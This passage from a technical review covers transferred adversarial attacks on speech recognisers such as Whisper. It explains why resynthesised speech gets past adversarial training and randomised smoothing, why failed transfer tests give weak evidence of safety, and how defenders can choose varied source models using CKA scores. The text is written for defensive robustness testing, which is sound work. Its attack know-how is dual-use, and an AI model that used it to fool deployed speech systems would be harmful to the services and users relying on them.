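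Adversarial training probably generalises poorly here because it makes a model robust to small additive noise, whereas resynthesised speech can differ greatly from the original waveform while sounding much the same. Resynthesis itself might also cause some of the hardened models' errors, but Liao and colleagues do not report how those models perform on resynthesised speech without an attack. Nobody seems to have tested TransferBreaker on resynthesised speech. A low WER would be surprising, since its training perturbations are also additive noise.

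A defender could add resynthesised speech to the training data. Liao and colleagues needed about 10 seconds per recording on one graphics processor, so 20,000 short clips would take roughly 56 hours. A defender who uses a frozen public model would need to generate the clips only once. It is unknown whether such training would work, or whether it would protect only against that particular encoder and vocoder.

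Randomised smoothing has a similar limit. The defender adds random noise to every recording before transcription to drown out the adversarial perturbation. Olivier and Raj tried it on Whisper-base under a white-box attack at 35 dB, and WER fell from 90.3% to 35.6%. On clean speech, however, WER rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. Louder smoothing noise raised WER further, to 37.6% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech. Smoothing's mathematical guarantee covers only perturbations with limited energy, so it doesn't extend to resynthesised speech that is far from the original waveform.

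### What a failed transfer proves

A successful transfer, with the right controls, proves that someone without a recogniser's weights can exploit a weakness in it. A failed transfer proves much less, because a different attack or source model might have succeeded. Chen and colleagues used a different attack to make three commands transfer between versions of DeepSpeech a year after thousands of attempts had failed.

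Testing an attack on more recordings does not show how well other attacks would work. If an attack fails on all of 100 recordings, its true success rate on similar recordings is probably below about 3%, but a different attack could still succeed more often. Nafez and colleagues' protected Whisper-medium for Polish had a WER of 24% with noise generated using the public model, but 44% with noise generated using a copy trained with the same defence on audiobooks. A defender who ran only the first test would badly underestimate the errors an attacker with such a copy could cause.

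Transfer also depends on the source model's random starting weights and on how many source models the attacker uses. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two source models with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights, and found that they differed noticeably in how well their adversarial examples transferred. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks on image classifiers succeeded steadily more often as they were computed on more models at once. If attacks from one or two source models fail, the defender therefore has only weak evidence that an attacker who can download twenty would also fail.

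Unlike outsiders, defenders can run a white-box attack on their own model. If a strong white-box attack fails, transferred noise of the same kind and loudness will probably fail too. The exception is a model whose gradients are too erratic to guide the attack, since noise crafted on another model may still fool it.

### Choosing the source models

No defender can test every possible source model. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose choosing a small, varied set of them by centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute CKA, a tester feeds the same inputs to two networks, records how similar each network's internal vectors are for every pair of inputs, and compares the two patterns to get a score from 0 to 1.

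Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two source models, preferably five or more. At least one should be similar to the target model, with a score of about 0.55 or higher, and at least one should be dissimilar, with a score of about 0.35 or lower. Perturbations from the similar model are the most likely to transfer, while those from the dissimilar model may reveal weaknesses that the others don't.

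This is sensible advice, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, and part of their case for infeasibility comes from research on poisoned training data, which is a different problem. They mention speech recognition only as another field with adversarial attacks. Their thresholds come from Klause and Bunzel (2025). *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* studied image networks and found that the success of some transferred attacks varied considerably. Speech models may need very different thresholds. Kahali and colleagues measured similarity of at least 0.946, on a comparable scale, between every encoder layer of Whisper-small and the same layer of a fine-tuned copy. It is also unclear whether similarity on clean speech predicts transfer between recognisers at all.

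Until someone tests that, the speech experiments themselves are a better guide. For a privately fine-tuned Whisper-medium, a reasonable set would include:

- the public Whisper-medium, which any attacker would try first
- a copy trained with the company's own method on different recordings
- another size of Whisper
- a different encoder-decoder model, such as Speech2Text
- a self-supervised CTC model, such as HuBERT Large

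The defender should use each source model to compute both additive noise and resynthesised speech, and should also attack several source models together. If all of these attacks fail, the defender can report the highest WER observed, along with the source models, attacks and noise levels that produced it.
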